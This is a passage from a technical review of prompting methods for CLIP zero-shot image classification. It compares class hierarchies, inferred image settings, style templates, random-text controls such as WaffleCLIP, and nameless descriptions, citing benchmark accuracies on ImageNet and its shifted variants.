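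The bird results are odd because "land use" and "food" both did better than "bird". The difference between "land use" and "bird" is only about 23 of 5,794 test images, so it may be chance. It is harder to explain why all five categories beat the default prompt. Few bird species have names with a second meaning, so there is little ambiguity to resolve, and the gain may come from the changed wording alone. The same doubt applies to EuroSAT, where calling satellite images "food" produced 7.0 of the 8.1 points gained, so the largest gain in the study is weak evidence that the category's meaning helps.

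### Parents and children from a class hierarchy

ImageNet is too varied for one broader category to cover all its classes, but each class has a parent in WordNet. Adding the parent to the class name greatly improves accuracy for a few classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that OpenCLIP classified none of the "sorrel" images correctly under that name and 98% under "common sorrel horse". Sorrel is a horse color in ImageNet, but the word more often refers to a plant. Accuracy on "bluetick" rose from 0% to 78% when the name became "Bluetick Coonhound". These changes have less effect on overall accuracy because each class is only a thousandth of ImageNet, and the five most improved names together add less than 0.4 points. OpenAI's list of class names already includes these corrections, so default prompts that use it name some broader categories.

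*Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea only where CLIP's prediction is unstable. The method classifies each image with the bare class names, with each half of the 80 standard templates, and with all 80. It also classifies a mirrored copy of the image. If any of these changes the top class, the image counts as uncertain. The results imply that about a fifth of ImageNet's test images were uncertain. With bare names, ViT-B/16 classified 21.58% of these correctly, compared with 64.18% of all images.

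For each uncertain image, the method reconsiders the five highest-scoring classes. It adds the parent to each name, as in "tusker which is a kind of elephant". If a class has children in WordNet, as "balloon" has "hot-air balloon", it also writes a text for each child. With $p$ as the parent of class $c$ and $c_1,\dots,c_r$ as its children, the new score is

$$s(x,c)=\max\{A(x,[c;p]),\,A(x,[c_1;p]),\dots,A(x,[c_r;p])\},$$

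where $[c;p]$ is the text that joins the two names. Taking the best match lowered accuracy when Roth and colleagues tried it with descriptors, but it makes more sense here. A picture of a balloon usually shows only one kind of balloon, so only one child needs to match.

This raised accuracy on the uncertain images to 38.71%. The next table gives ViT-B/16's accuracy on all images.

| Text for each class | ImageNet | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
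|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare class name | 64.18 | 58.06 | 44.71 | 26.12 | 56.88 |
| Parents and children | 67.78 | 61.07 | 47.28 | 29.23 | 59.46 |
| 80 templates | 68.48 | 62.02 | 48.52 | 30.59 | 60.21 |
| 80 templates, parents and children | 68.86 | 62.00 | 48.26 | 31.07 | 60.62 |

The hierarchy adds 3.6 points over bare names on ImageNet and 2.6 to 3.1 points on the shifted sets. This gain shrinks less on sketches than the gain from descriptors does. However, the template ensemble alone is more accurate than the hierarchy on all five sets. Adding the hierarchy to the ensemble changes accuracy by less than half a point, and lowers it on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. These results suggest that the two methods mostly correct the same mistakes, although Ge and colleagues call them complementary.

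A successor, *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025), uses the hierarchy to get better descriptions from a language model. Liang and Davis ask the model how a class looks different from its neighbors in the hierarchy and from the neighbors of its ancestors. For example, they ask how a cleaver looks different from a letter opener, a hatchet and a power tool. They also ask what the class looks like, with its ancestor in brackets, which stops the model from reading "hay" as the greeting "hey".

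With a high-resolution version of ViT-L/14 and descriptions from GPT-3.5, this method scored 77.12% on ImageNet, compared with 76.58% for the template ensemble and 76.53% for CuPL. Its average over five datasets was 78.49%, versus 76.19% for the ensemble and 77.51% for CuPL. The ImageNet gain depends on the language model, since the method scored 76.45% with descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly below the ensemble. Liang and Davis mainly wanted to make wrong answers less severe, meaning closer to the right class in the hierarchy, and they did not test on the shifted versions of ImageNet.

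### Inferring the setting from the image

*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds information about the image, rather than the class, to the prompt. Its prompts look like "a photo of a dog, upside-down" or "a photo of a waterbird, on land". The test images aren't labeled with their settings, so CLIP first has to infer them.

Let $s(y,z)$ be the score of the text that names class $y$ and setting $z$. The first step estimates the probability of each setting by adding up the evidence over all classes:

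$$\hat p(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{y}e^{s(y,z)/T}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_{y}e^{s(y,z')/T}} .$$

Here $T$ is an extra temperature. The second step computes the probability of each class given the setting, then averages over settings:

$$p(y\mid x,z)=\frac{e^{s(y,z)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{s(y',z)}},\qquad p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,\hat p(z\mid x).$$

Suppose a landbird is photographed over water. With prompts that name only the class, "waterbird" may score highest because it also matches the water. Suppose the prompts that add the setting score 27 for "landbird, on water", 26.5 for "waterbird, on water", 24 for "landbird, on land" and 24.5 for "waterbird, on land". With $T=1$, the first step gives water a probability of 92%. Landbird then has a probability of 62% given water, and 60% averaged over both settings. Both high-scoring prompts mention water, so the water no longer favors one bird over the other.

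At $T=1$, the denominator of the second step cancels the numerator of the first, so $p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\sum_z e^{s(y,z)}$, a sum of exponentiated scores over many prompts for the class. Unlike a template ensemble, this sum gives the most weight to the settings that fit the image best.

To test the effect of naming an image's true setting in the prompt, An and colleagues altered ImageNet images in 13 ways, such as flipping them upside down, inverting their colors or adding noise. Naming the true alteration raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and letting CLIP infer it raised accuracy by 1.17. But a wrong setting, such as "upright" for a flipped image, still added 0.57 points, and a random string added 0.64. About half of the gain doesn't depend on the setting being right. One likely reason is that the prompts with settings averaged three texts per class, while the baseline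 used one.

The shifted test sets give more encouraging results. The table shows accuracy with ViT-B/16.

| Text for each class | ImageNet | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 66.72 | 60.85 | 46.16 | 47.80 | 73.99 |
| Random strings in place of settings | 67.59 | 61.27 | 47.63 | 49.74 | 75.53 |
| 80 templates | 68.32 | 61.93 | 48.26 | 49.95 | 77.71 |
| Four inferred attributes | 68.71 | 62.32 | 49.10 | 51.39 | 78.38 |

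Compared with the template ensemble, PerceptionCLIP gained 0.4 points on ImageNet, 0.8 on sketches and 1.4 on ImageNet-A. Descriptions showed the opposite pattern. By the formula for small changes in effective robustness, PerceptionCLIP increases robustness on sketches unless standard models gain more than about two points on sketches for each point on ImageNet.

The gains are small, though, and involved some tuning. An and colleagues combined the attributes that worked best individually and chose $T$ for each dataset based on accuracy. The choice of $T$ matters little, since $T=1$ still beats the ensemble on all five sets. The list of attributes probably matters more, because it includes an "art" attribute with values such as "sketch", "cartoon" and "tattoo", which are among the styles in the shifted sets. PerceptionCLIP can infer an image's style only if someone has already included that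 style in the list.

### When the background misleads

Some datasets test directly whether a classifier relies on an image's setting. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The key measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Encoder | No background | "On land" or "on water" | Nine more backgrounds |
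|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.47 / 16.07 | 88.78 / 16.07 | 90.32 / 35.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.34 / 47.28 | 89.80 / 66.07 | 78.60 / 60.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.34 / 26.79 | 82.98 / 16.07 | 85.80 / 41.07 |
| ViT-L/14 | 90.55 / 44.64 | 86.44 / 44.94 | 87.74 / 61.12 |

Naming only land and water raised worst-group accuracy a great deal with ViT-B/32, barely changed it with ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, and lowered it with ViT-B/16. A longer list, with backgrounds such as "in forest" and "on a branch", raised worst-group accuracy with all four encoders but lowered average accuracy, by almost 9 points with ViT-B/32. An and colleagues ran this test on the training images, where the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images. ResNet-50's improvement from 16.07% to 35.71% with the longer list would be 11 more correct images in that group.

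A similar test used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which hair color is correlated with gender. With ViT-L/14, adding gender to the prompt narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 9.6 to 6.0 points, but both accuracies fell. Compared with the original prompt, adding gender, age and race together raised worst-group accuracy from 77.36% to 80.84% but lowered average accuracy from 86.98% to 83.04%.

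Heatmaps give some evidence about the mechanism. An and colleagues analyzed the Waterbirds test images with Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction and displays the result as a heatmap. Naming the correct background raised the bird's share of the estimated contribution from 62.8% to 66.3%. With a wrong background or a random string, the share was slightly below 62.8%. The increase is modest, but unlike the accuracy gains on altered images, it appeared only when the text was correct.

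### Templates matched to the test images

When the user knows that all the test images are sketches, the simplest approach is to write "a sketch of a" in every prompt. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* on DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 classes in several styles. Adding the style to the prompt raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy over five styles from 51.3% to 54.3%. The largest gain was on "quickdraw" images (rough doodles), from 13.1% to 17.7%. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, the average rose only from 80.4% to 80.9%. Adding "clipart" to the prompt raised accuracy by 2.4 points on DomainNet's clipart images but didn't change it on OfficeHome's.

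These templates use knowledge of the shift, so their results show how well CLIP can classify sketches once someone has identified them as sketches. This is useful in practice, because users often know what kind of images they have. But it does not show whether a prompt fixed in advance would stay accurate under an unexpected shift.

The standard template ensemble falls in between, since it already includes templates for sketches and paintings. Kempf and colleagues added templates such as "a quickdraw of a" and "a clipart of a" to the ensemble for their DomainNet tests. Adding them requires knowing which styles will occur, but not the style of each image.

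Researchers can also test class descriptions by adding them to a matched template, so that both sides of the comparison use the same knowledge. Gare and colleagues (2026) did this with their five style templates for each test set. The scores below are for ResNet-50.

| Prompt | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a" plus class name | 51.34 | 33.30 | 21.61 | 56.20 |
| Style template plus class name | 52.10 | 35.31 | 22.58 | 59.29 |
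| Style template, class name and 5 attributes | 52.97 | 35.28 | 23.65 | 58.63 |
| Style template, class name and 100 attributes | 53.78 | 36.04 | 23.78 | 60.44 |

The style words added 2.0 points on sketches and 3.1 on ImageNet-R. They also added 0.8 points on ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs, so some of the gain probably comes from averaging five templates instead of using one. When the prompt includes the style, five attributes per class no longer help on sketches, and they lower accuracy on ImageNet-R. A hundred attributes still help on all four sets, though part of that gain may also come from averaging.

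Other methods put more of the setting into the prompt. *DomainVerse* (2024) inserts the known weather, season, time of day, viewpoint and degree of occlusion, as in "a photo of a {class} in clear autumn day from side with light occlusion". *Training-Free Test-Time Adaptation with Brownian Distance Covariance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares each image with 2,000 short texts about materials, colors, backgrounds and other attributes, and puts the best matches before "photo of a" in every class's prompt. Nobody has to identify the shift beforehand, but each new combination of words requires new text vectors for all the classes. Because the list includes colors and materials, the chosen words may describe the object as well as its setting.

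## Replacing descriptions with random words

Replacing a default prompt with several descriptors changes both the content and the number of texts. In 2023, Roth and colleagues separated these two effects with a control called WaffleCLIP. It keeps the class name and sentence structure of Menon and Vondrick's prompts but replaces the descriptor with random words or characters, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". The random text contains no information about waffles, so any accuracy gain it produces must come from something other than description.

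### How much of the gain random text reproduces

Roth and colleagues first drew a small random set from all of a dataset's GPT-3 descriptors and attached the same set to every class, so the descriptors no longer described how the classes differ. With ViT-B/32, average accuracy over eight datasets was still 58.16%, compared with 58.56% when each class had its own descriptors and 57.34% with the default prompt.

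WaffleCLIP replaces the real descriptors with 30 random texts per class, half made of words and half of characters. Each text has about as many words as the dataset's class names. The table shows average accuracy over the same eight datasets.

| Text for each class | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 52.51 | 57.34 | 67.34 |
| Class name plus descriptors | 54.77 | 58.56 | 69.14 |
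| Class name plus random text | 54.20 | 58.57 | 68.95 |

Random text produces the same gain as descriptors with ViT-B/32, about 90% of it with ViT-L/14 and 75% with ResNet-50. The remaining differences are no larger than the differences between kinds of random text. With ResNet-50, for example, random words alone scored 55.24%, better than the descriptors, and random characters alone scored 53.79%.

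However, WaffleCLIP uses 30 prompts per class, whereas GPT-3 wrote about six descriptors per class for ImageNet. The shared set of real descriptors is a fairer comparison because it matches the average number of GPT-3 descriptors per class. Each class's own descriptors beat the shared set by 0.4 points with ViT-B/32 and 0.3 with ViT-L/14. This difference is a reasonable first estimate of what the descriptors' meaning adds, though it is smaller than the variation between random draws.

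Under distribution shift, random text did better than descriptors. With ViT-B/32, random text scored 67.31% on ImageNet-R, 42.00% on ImageNet-Sketch and 31.52% on ImageNet-A, while descriptors had lowered accuracy on two of these sets. *Descriptor and Word Soups* (Liao, Tsiligkaridis and Kulis, 2023) repeated the comparison with ViT-B/16 and 16 random texts per class. The next table gives the change from the default prompt in both studies, in percentage points.

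| Encoder and text | ImageNet (ID) | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, random text | +1.30 | +1.21 | +1.27 | +1.89 | +1.34 |
| ViT-B/16, random text | +1.0 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| ViT-B/16, descriptors | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| ViT-B/16, 80 templates | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +3.8 |

With ViT-B/16, descriptors help more than random text on ImageNet but less on three of the four shifted sets. The information in them seems to help on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't carry over to sketches and art. Descriptors do raise accuracy on ImageNet-R here, unlike with ViT-B/32. Random text is also more likely to improve effective robustness. For ViT-B/32 on sketches, it does so if standard models gain less than about 0.98 points on sketches for each point on ImageNet, while descriptors do so only if that gain is below 0.32.

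These gains may not extend to stronger models. Liao and colleagues also tested larger models from the OpenCLIP project. With ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the four shifted sets was 64.88% for the default prompt, 64.96% for descriptors and 64.47% for random text. With the largest, ViT-g/14, both kinds of added text slightly lowered accuracy. OpenCLIP's training data differ from OpenAI's, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

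### Why averaging can help

One can think of a prompt's vector as a class signal plus noise from the wording. For class $y$ and wording $k$,

$$g(t_{y,k})=s_y+u_k+v_{y,k}.$$

Here $s_y$ is the part that all prompts for the class share, $u_k$ is the effect of the wording on every class, and $v_{y,k}$ is the effect of the wording specific to this class. If all classes use the same wordings, $u_k$ cancels, like the shared effect of a category word, so only $v_{y,k}$ can cause mistakes. Averaging shrinks $v_{y,k}$ when different wordings push the vector in different directions.

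Suppose an image shows a cougar, and the class signals alone would give affinities of 0.260 for cougar and 0.255 for lynx. Four wordings shift these values as follows.

| Wording | Cougar | Lynx | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.261 | Lynx |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.247 | Cougar |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.256 | Cougar |
| 4 | 0.257 | 0.258 | Lynx |
| Mean | 0.2595 | 0.2555 | Cougar |

Two of the four wordings give the wrong answer, but averaging all four gives the right one, even though none of them contains any information about cougars.

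If the noise were independent across wordings, averaging $K$ of them would divide its standard deviation by $\sqrt K$, or about 5.5 for 30 prompts. In practice, the prompts share a class name and most of a sentence, so their noise is probably correlated. If each prompt's noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two prompts have correlation $r$, the variance of the mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

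With $r=0.5$, eight prompts reduce the variance by 44% and 30 prompts by 48%, and no number of prompts can reduce it by more than 50%. This fits the results of Roth and colleagues, who found that four pairs of random texts, or eight texts, were already competitive with descriptors and that very large numbers added little.

Another of their tests shows the role of $u_k$. When they gave each class a different random set of real descriptors, accuracy with ViT-B/32 was 56.82%, below both the default prompt and the 58.16% obtained by giving all classes the same random set. With different wordings, $u_k$ no longer cancels, so some classes get an arbitrary advantage. Using five times as many descriptors per class averaged out most of this noise and raised accuracy to 58.02%.

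Roth and colleagues also tried adding random noise directly to the vectors instead of changing the text. They drew 30 random vectors around each default prompt's vector and averaged them. Small amounts of noise reproduced the default accuracy, and larger amounts lowered it. Under the model above, this may be because the default prompt's vector already contains its own wording noise, $v_{y,1}$, and random vectors centered on it average back to that same vector. Averaging can only cancel errors that differ, so it helps when each prompt has a new wording and therefore a different error.

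Text without class information can also help without averaging. Liao and colleagues appended the same phrase to every class name. With "which can vary in size from small to large", ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.5%. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, "which is a medium-sized, short-haired cat" raised accuracy from 88.4% to 91.4%, even though they attached it to the dogs as well, but "which is a boat with sails" lowered it to 81.5%. Liao and colleagues think a good phrase describes the dataset as a whole, much as a broad category does, and so moves the texts closer to their matching images. Some of the gain from real descriptors could come from the same effect.

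The word soup method builds chains of common words one word at a time, keeping a word if it raises accuracy on a small labeled sample of ImageNet. One resulting chain is "similar vary mention etc." Eight chains scored 69.4% on ImageNet and averaged 59.9% on the four shifted sets, compared with 68.6% and 58.4% for GPT-3's descriptors. The selection used labels, so this isn't a zero-shot result, but the chains contain nothing about any class. A single unselected chain can lower accuracy substantially. For example, adding "ideal ips filename." to every class name reduced ImageNet accuracy to 59.7%.

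Random text worked slightly better on average than the same number of ordinary templates, which suggests that varied wording isn't all that matters. Roth and colleagues compared 30 random texts with 30 templates drawn from the standard 80 on eleven datasets. With ViT-B/32, random text averaged 56.31%, templates 55.58% and the default prompt 55.01%. Random text won on eight of the eleven datasets. This may be because some templates name a style, such as a tattoo or a video game, that none of the test images have. On pet breeds, the templates scored 1.8 points below the default prompt. Naming these styles probably helps on ImageNet-R, where the full set of 80 templates gained more than random text did.

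### Evidence that meaning still matters

The strongest evidence that CLIP responds to the content of descriptors comes from an experiment in which Roth and colleagues swapped whole descriptor lists between classes. With ViT-B/32, average accuracy fell from 58.56% to 55.03%, below the default prompt's 57.34%. The other two encoders showed the same pattern. The number of prompts and the pool of descriptors stayed the same, so the drop isolates the effect of matching descriptors to classes. Averaging can't correct the error because all the descriptors in a swapped list describe the same wrong class.

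But wrong descriptions can hurt accuracy even when correct ones help little. Accuracy with correct descriptions differed by only a few tenths of a point from accuracy with neutral text, which is the better baseline for measuring their benefit. The damage also varies by dataset. Swapping lists lowered accuracy by almost 10 points on EuroSAT's satellite images but made almost no difference on bird species (52.47% before and 52.52% after). The bird descriptors apparently contained almost nothing that CLIP could use to tell species apart.

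Shuffling the words within each class's list is a milder test, since it keeps the vocabulary but breaks up the phrases. It lowered average accuracy by one point, to 57.55%, so the phrases seem to improve accuracy slightly beyond what their individual words contribute.

Real descriptors also changed more of the default prompt's predictions than random text did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This was true even on EuroSAT and Food101, where random text was more accurate overall. This shows that descriptors move the class vectors further, but not necessarily in a better direction.

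With ViT-B/32, Roth and colleagues got their best result, 60.21%, by combining random text, descriptors and broad categories. Random text alone scored 58.57%, and random text with categories scored 59.47%, so the descriptors added 0.74 points. Over half of this came from EuroSAT. With ViT-L/14 and no categories, adding descriptors to random text raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 68.95% to 69.53%. The largest gain there was 2.4 points on textures. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the descriptors' meaning, because a mixture of random and real text is more varied than random text alone.

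In direct comparisons, descriptors also beat random text most consistently on textures, by 0.8 points with ViT-B/32, 1.8 with ResNet-50 and 2.7 with ViT-L/14. This agrees with the evidence that descriptions add more to texture names than to most other class names.

Roth and colleagues also reasoned that if the meaning of descriptors helped, scoring each class by its best-matching descriptor should be enough. Over eleven datasets, this method scored 54.74%, compared with 56.05% for the average over descriptors and 55.01% for the default prompt. They count this as evidence that meaning doesn't help, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The method is open to accidental matches and favors classes with longer descriptor lists, so it could fail even when most descriptors are informative.

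Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) found in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* that the result depends on the descriptors. They used labeled images to select five descriptions that distinguish each class from the classes most easily confused with it. With these descriptions, the best match scored 55.63% on birds and the average scored 55.89%. On flowers, the best match scored higher, at 68.29% against 66.99%.

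### Descriptions that a model prefers

Instead of testing text that people or GPT-3 consider informative, one can search for the text that a CLIP-style model matches most strongly to the images. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, did this by training a language model, Mistral-7B, with reinforcement learning. Mistral answered 25 questions about each class, and each answer $t$ earned a reward based on its affinity with $n$ images of the class:

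$$R(t)=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A(x_i,t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale. The KL term measures how far Mistral has drifted from its original behavior, and penalizing this drift with weight $\beta$ keeps the text readable. Over many rounds, Mistral learned to write text that the image–text model scores highly.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues repeated this for seven models and six datasets of similar classes, such as dog breeds and car models. In 33 of the 42 model-dataset combinations, the 25 preferred descriptions beat the 80 standard templates. The researchers then had ChatGPT sort the descriptions from these 33 combinations into informative ones, which add knowledge about the class, and uninformative ones, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. ChatGPT's labels matched their own for 86% of a sample.

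In 10 of the 33 successful runs, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative, so the uninformative ones produced almost all of the gain. In the other 23, the two groups were tested separately, and uninformative descriptions alone gave a considerable gain in 16. In total, uninformative text contributed substantially in 26 of the successful runs, or 62% of all 42. The results for OpenAI's CLIP were mixed.

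| Dataset | 80 templates | All preferred descriptions | Uninformative only | Informative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 63.31 | 73.65 | 72.19 | 73.77 |
| Pet breeds | 84.68 | 88.34 | 87.49 | 87.90 |
| Birds | 51.48 | 53.54 | 46.50 | 52.88 |
| Dog breeds | 59.59 | 61.49 | 60.71 | 60.34 |
| Aircraft | 21.36 | 22.89 | 23.58 | 22.17 |
| Cars | 60.15 | 60.88 | 60.17 | 59.74 |

Only on birds do the informative descriptions have a clear advantage, and uninformative text does slightly better on dogs, aircraft and cars.

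Many informative descriptions were not visual and instead gave a habitat or country of origin. In 15 of the 19 runs where informative descriptions alone improved accuracy, non-visual ones produced much or nearly all of the gain. On flowers, CLIP scored 73.54% with non-visual descriptions and 66.92% with visual ones. One of CLIP's preferred texts for the lenten rose calls it "Helleborus spp.", a plant native to Europe. A scientific name like this works as another name for the class, which may explain part of the large gain on flowers.

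However, the search is biased toward uninformative text. The reward depends only on how well a description matches images of its own class, so a phrase typical of web captions can earn a high reward by raising affinity with nearly any photo, even if it doesn't help distinguish between classes. The accuracy gains are a separate check on whether the descriptions distinguish classes, but the training used labeled images, unlike the templates. The results therefore show that wording alone can make a large difference, but they give much less evidence about how well CLIP can use a good visual description.

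Preferred descriptions also differ between models. Those for SigLIP, a later model from Google, resembled website instructions and photo credits, and the one for a Chihuahua ended up as a story about a dead pet named Huey. Adding "Click to enlarge." to a single default prompt raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.23% to 78.24% but lowered CLIP's from 58.52% to 58.26%. Since this test used only one prompt, averaging can't explain the gain, which probably reflects the captions in SigLIP's training data. DFN, the most accurate of the seven models on most of the datasets, benefited least from the procedure. Its preferred descriptions beat the templates on only two datasets and scored almost three points lower on aircraft.

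### Which later descriptions beat random text

Random text has since become a common baseline. *Visual-Text Cross Alignment* (2024), for instance, includes it in tests on ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -A and -R. Whether descriptions beat random text depends largely on how they were produced.

In *LLMs as Visual Explainers* by Han, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), Menon and Vondrick's descriptors averaged 64.16% over nine datasets with ViT-B/32, compared with 64.00% for random text with broad categories. CuPL's full sentences did a little better, at 64.62%. Their lead was larger on ImageNet, at 1.2 points, and the original papers' scores show a similar gap of 1.1. CuPL uses more prompts, but since gains from averaging level off early, its sentences probably add some useful information.

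Han and colleagues improved descriptions much further by having GPT-4 revise them over ten rounds. After each round, GPT-4 received a list of the classes CLIP still confused, replaced descriptors that seemed useless and combined the best sets. The final descriptions averaged 68.09%, four points above random text. But the revisions relied on labeled images, so part of the gain comes from fitting the text to CLIP, as with word soup.

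Ma and colleagues compared random text with their own selected descriptions and with FuDD, a method by Esfandiarpoor and Bach that uses a language model to describe the differences between similar classes. All scores are for ViT-B/32 with the class name in every prompt. The numbers in parentheses are the maximum number of texts per class.

| Dataset | Random text (30) | FuDD (1,842) | Selected with labels (5) | Selected with labels (50) |
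|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.31 | 64.19 | 61.59 | 63.51 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 55.92 | 56.75 | 53.61 | 55.41 |
| Birds | 52.38 | 54.30 | 55.89 | 56.45 |
| EuroSAT | 44.31 | 45.18 | 50.05 | 44.46 |
| Scenes | 40.56 | 42.17 | 42.77 | 43.62 |
| Textures | 43.16 | 44.84 | 48.83 | 47.66 |
| Flowers | 66.27 | 67.62 | 66.99 | 69.51 |

FuDD beats random text on all seven datasets, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. It can use up to 1,842 prompts per class, but Roth and colleagues found little benefit from doubling the number of random texts beyond 30, so the number of prompts alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Descriptions that contrast similar classes seem to contain more useful information than descriptions of each class separately. The five selected descriptions beat random text by over 5 points on textures and satellite images, but do worse than random text on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

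To remove the averaging effect, Ma and colleagues also ran a version in which only one prompt contains the class name, so the descriptions no longer supply reworded versions of it. They chose the weight of the name prompt that worked best for each method and dataset. On ImageNet, the name prompt alone scored 61.87%, descriptions assigned to classes at random 61.88%, GPT-3's assignments 61.99%, and descriptions selected with image feedback 62.57%. On textures, random, GPT-3 and selected descriptions scored 43.24%, 43.09% and 47.23%, respectively. Without the averaging effect, GPT-3's descriptions therefore added almost nothing on these datasets, while the selected ones still helped.

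Those selected descriptions are not always accurate. For one image, the method selected "stretchy and flexible" and "often surrounded by loose debris" as descriptions of a crosshatched texture. Such phrases can separate classes in CLIP's vector space without describing what a person would see. Correct descriptions therefore don't explain all of even these gains.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for differences between random text and real descriptors that accuracy doesn't reveal. They tested ViT-L/14 on two bird datasets and CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects and animals, and found comparable accuracy with both kinds of text. They then removed the class names and represented each image by its affinities with all the remaining texts. For each image, they checked how many of its nearest neighbors in this representation were also neighbors according to DINOv2,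 a model trained only on images. Real descriptors gave much more overlap than random text did, and class names gave the most. Part of the difference may arise because random texts are shared across classes, which leaves fewer distinct phrases once the class names are removed.

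## Removing the class name from the description

If a prompt includes the class name, we can't tell whether the description could identify the class by itself. When Lin and colleagues left class names in every descriptor, they found no consistent relation between a method's accuracy and how well its descriptors captured which images are alike. They saw clearer trends only after removing the names.

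### How much accuracy is left

Gare and colleagues reduced each of Menon and Vondrick's prompts to the bare descriptor, such as "large eyes", and classified with a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Descriptors | ImageNet | -V2 | -Sketch | -A | -R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the class name | 59.47 | 52.84 | 33.75 | 23.51 | 57.32 |
| Without the class name | 15.50 | 14.00 | 9.60 | 8.57 | 17.91 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 26% | 26% | 28% | 36% | 31% |

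Guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so the descriptors carry information about the classes. But removing the class name cuts their ImageNet accuracy by about three quarters, to far below the 55.31% that the class name scores alone.

Buettner and Kovashka (2023) had earlier found a similar pattern in *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition*, where they edited GPT-3's descriptions of the ImageNet-V2 classes. With lists of descriptors, deleting the adjectives or swapping them for random ones barely changed accuracy. With one full sentence per class, random adjectives lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, perhaps because the sentences averaged 2.4 adjectives each and the descriptors only 0.9. Replacing the class name with "an object" lowered it by up to 40.5 points, even though some of the edited texts still hinted strongly at the class.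 The one for a hockey puck, for example, mentioned ice hockey.

In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) ran the test on six datasets, each made up of similar classes. They replaced each class name with a broader category, such as "bird" for "rhinoceros auklet". They compared descriptions written as free-form sentences about the whole object with descriptions made of short phrases, in the style of Menon and Vondrick, that each give one attribute of one part. The scores below are for ViT-L/14.

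| Dataset | Name only | Sentences without the name | Short phrases without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 65.6 | 26.5 | 5.5 |
| Pet breeds | 87.9 | 49.0 | 17.1 |
| Cars | 72.1 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| Birds | 62.6 | 19.8 | 3.6 |
| Flowers | 72.3 | 24.4 | 5.6 |
| Food | 78.7 | 65.0 | 40.4 |

Food is the exception, possibly because descriptions of dishes list ingredients, which captions often name. On the other datasets, short phrases score only a few points above chance, except on pet breeds, which have only 37 classes. A stronger encoder helps much more with names than with descriptions. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised accuracy on birds from 51.5% to 62.6% with the name alone and from 15.1% to 19.8% with nameless sentences, but did not raise it with nameless phrases.

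*MADS* (Qu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also shows the advantage of full sentences, by removing the class names from two existing sets of descriptions. On birds, accuracy fell from 57.1% to 4.1% with Menon and Vondrick's descriptors and from 57.2% to 16.1% with CuPL's sentences. On flowers, it fell from 70.7% to 7.5% with the descriptors and from 72.5% to 29.4% with the sentences. A sentence is more like the captions CLIP learned from, and it ties several attributes to one object, whereas a phrase like "long tail" fits hundreds of animals.

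These scores limit how much the descriptions can contribute in ordinary prompts, but they don't show that the descriptions contribute nothing. If the names of two birds match an image equally well, a description that could never pick the right bird out of 200 might still decide between those two. Part of the drop in scores also comes from the descriptions themselves rather than from CLIP. One description that Baron and colleagues used for a 2012 Acura sedan reads "It is a four-door luxury vehicle with a distinct exterior and interior", and no person could identify the car from that.

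### Whether CLIP recognizes the attributes

Poor texts can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP also does poorly on single attributes. Baron and colleagues had GPT-4 write statements about bird species, such as "A bird with red wings", along with five false versions of each that changed the attribute. CLIP gave the true statement the highest affinity 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It did better on color and size (38% each) than on shape (23%). For head shape, it was right only 2% of the time, far below chance, so it must have systematically scored one of the wrong words higher than the right one.

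GPT-4's vision model scored between 72% and 81% on the same questions, but the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor. GPT-4 had written the "true" statements from the species names, without looking at the photographs. A model that recognizes the species can therefore answer from memorized facts about it. The statements might also be wrong for some photographs, such as one of a young bird.

### The typical-case explanation

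Gare and colleagues attribute the problem to the language model, which describes only the typical member of a class. In their strawberry example, "red" lowers the correct class's score on colorless sketches, while attributes such as "heart-shaped" and "dotted" still apply.

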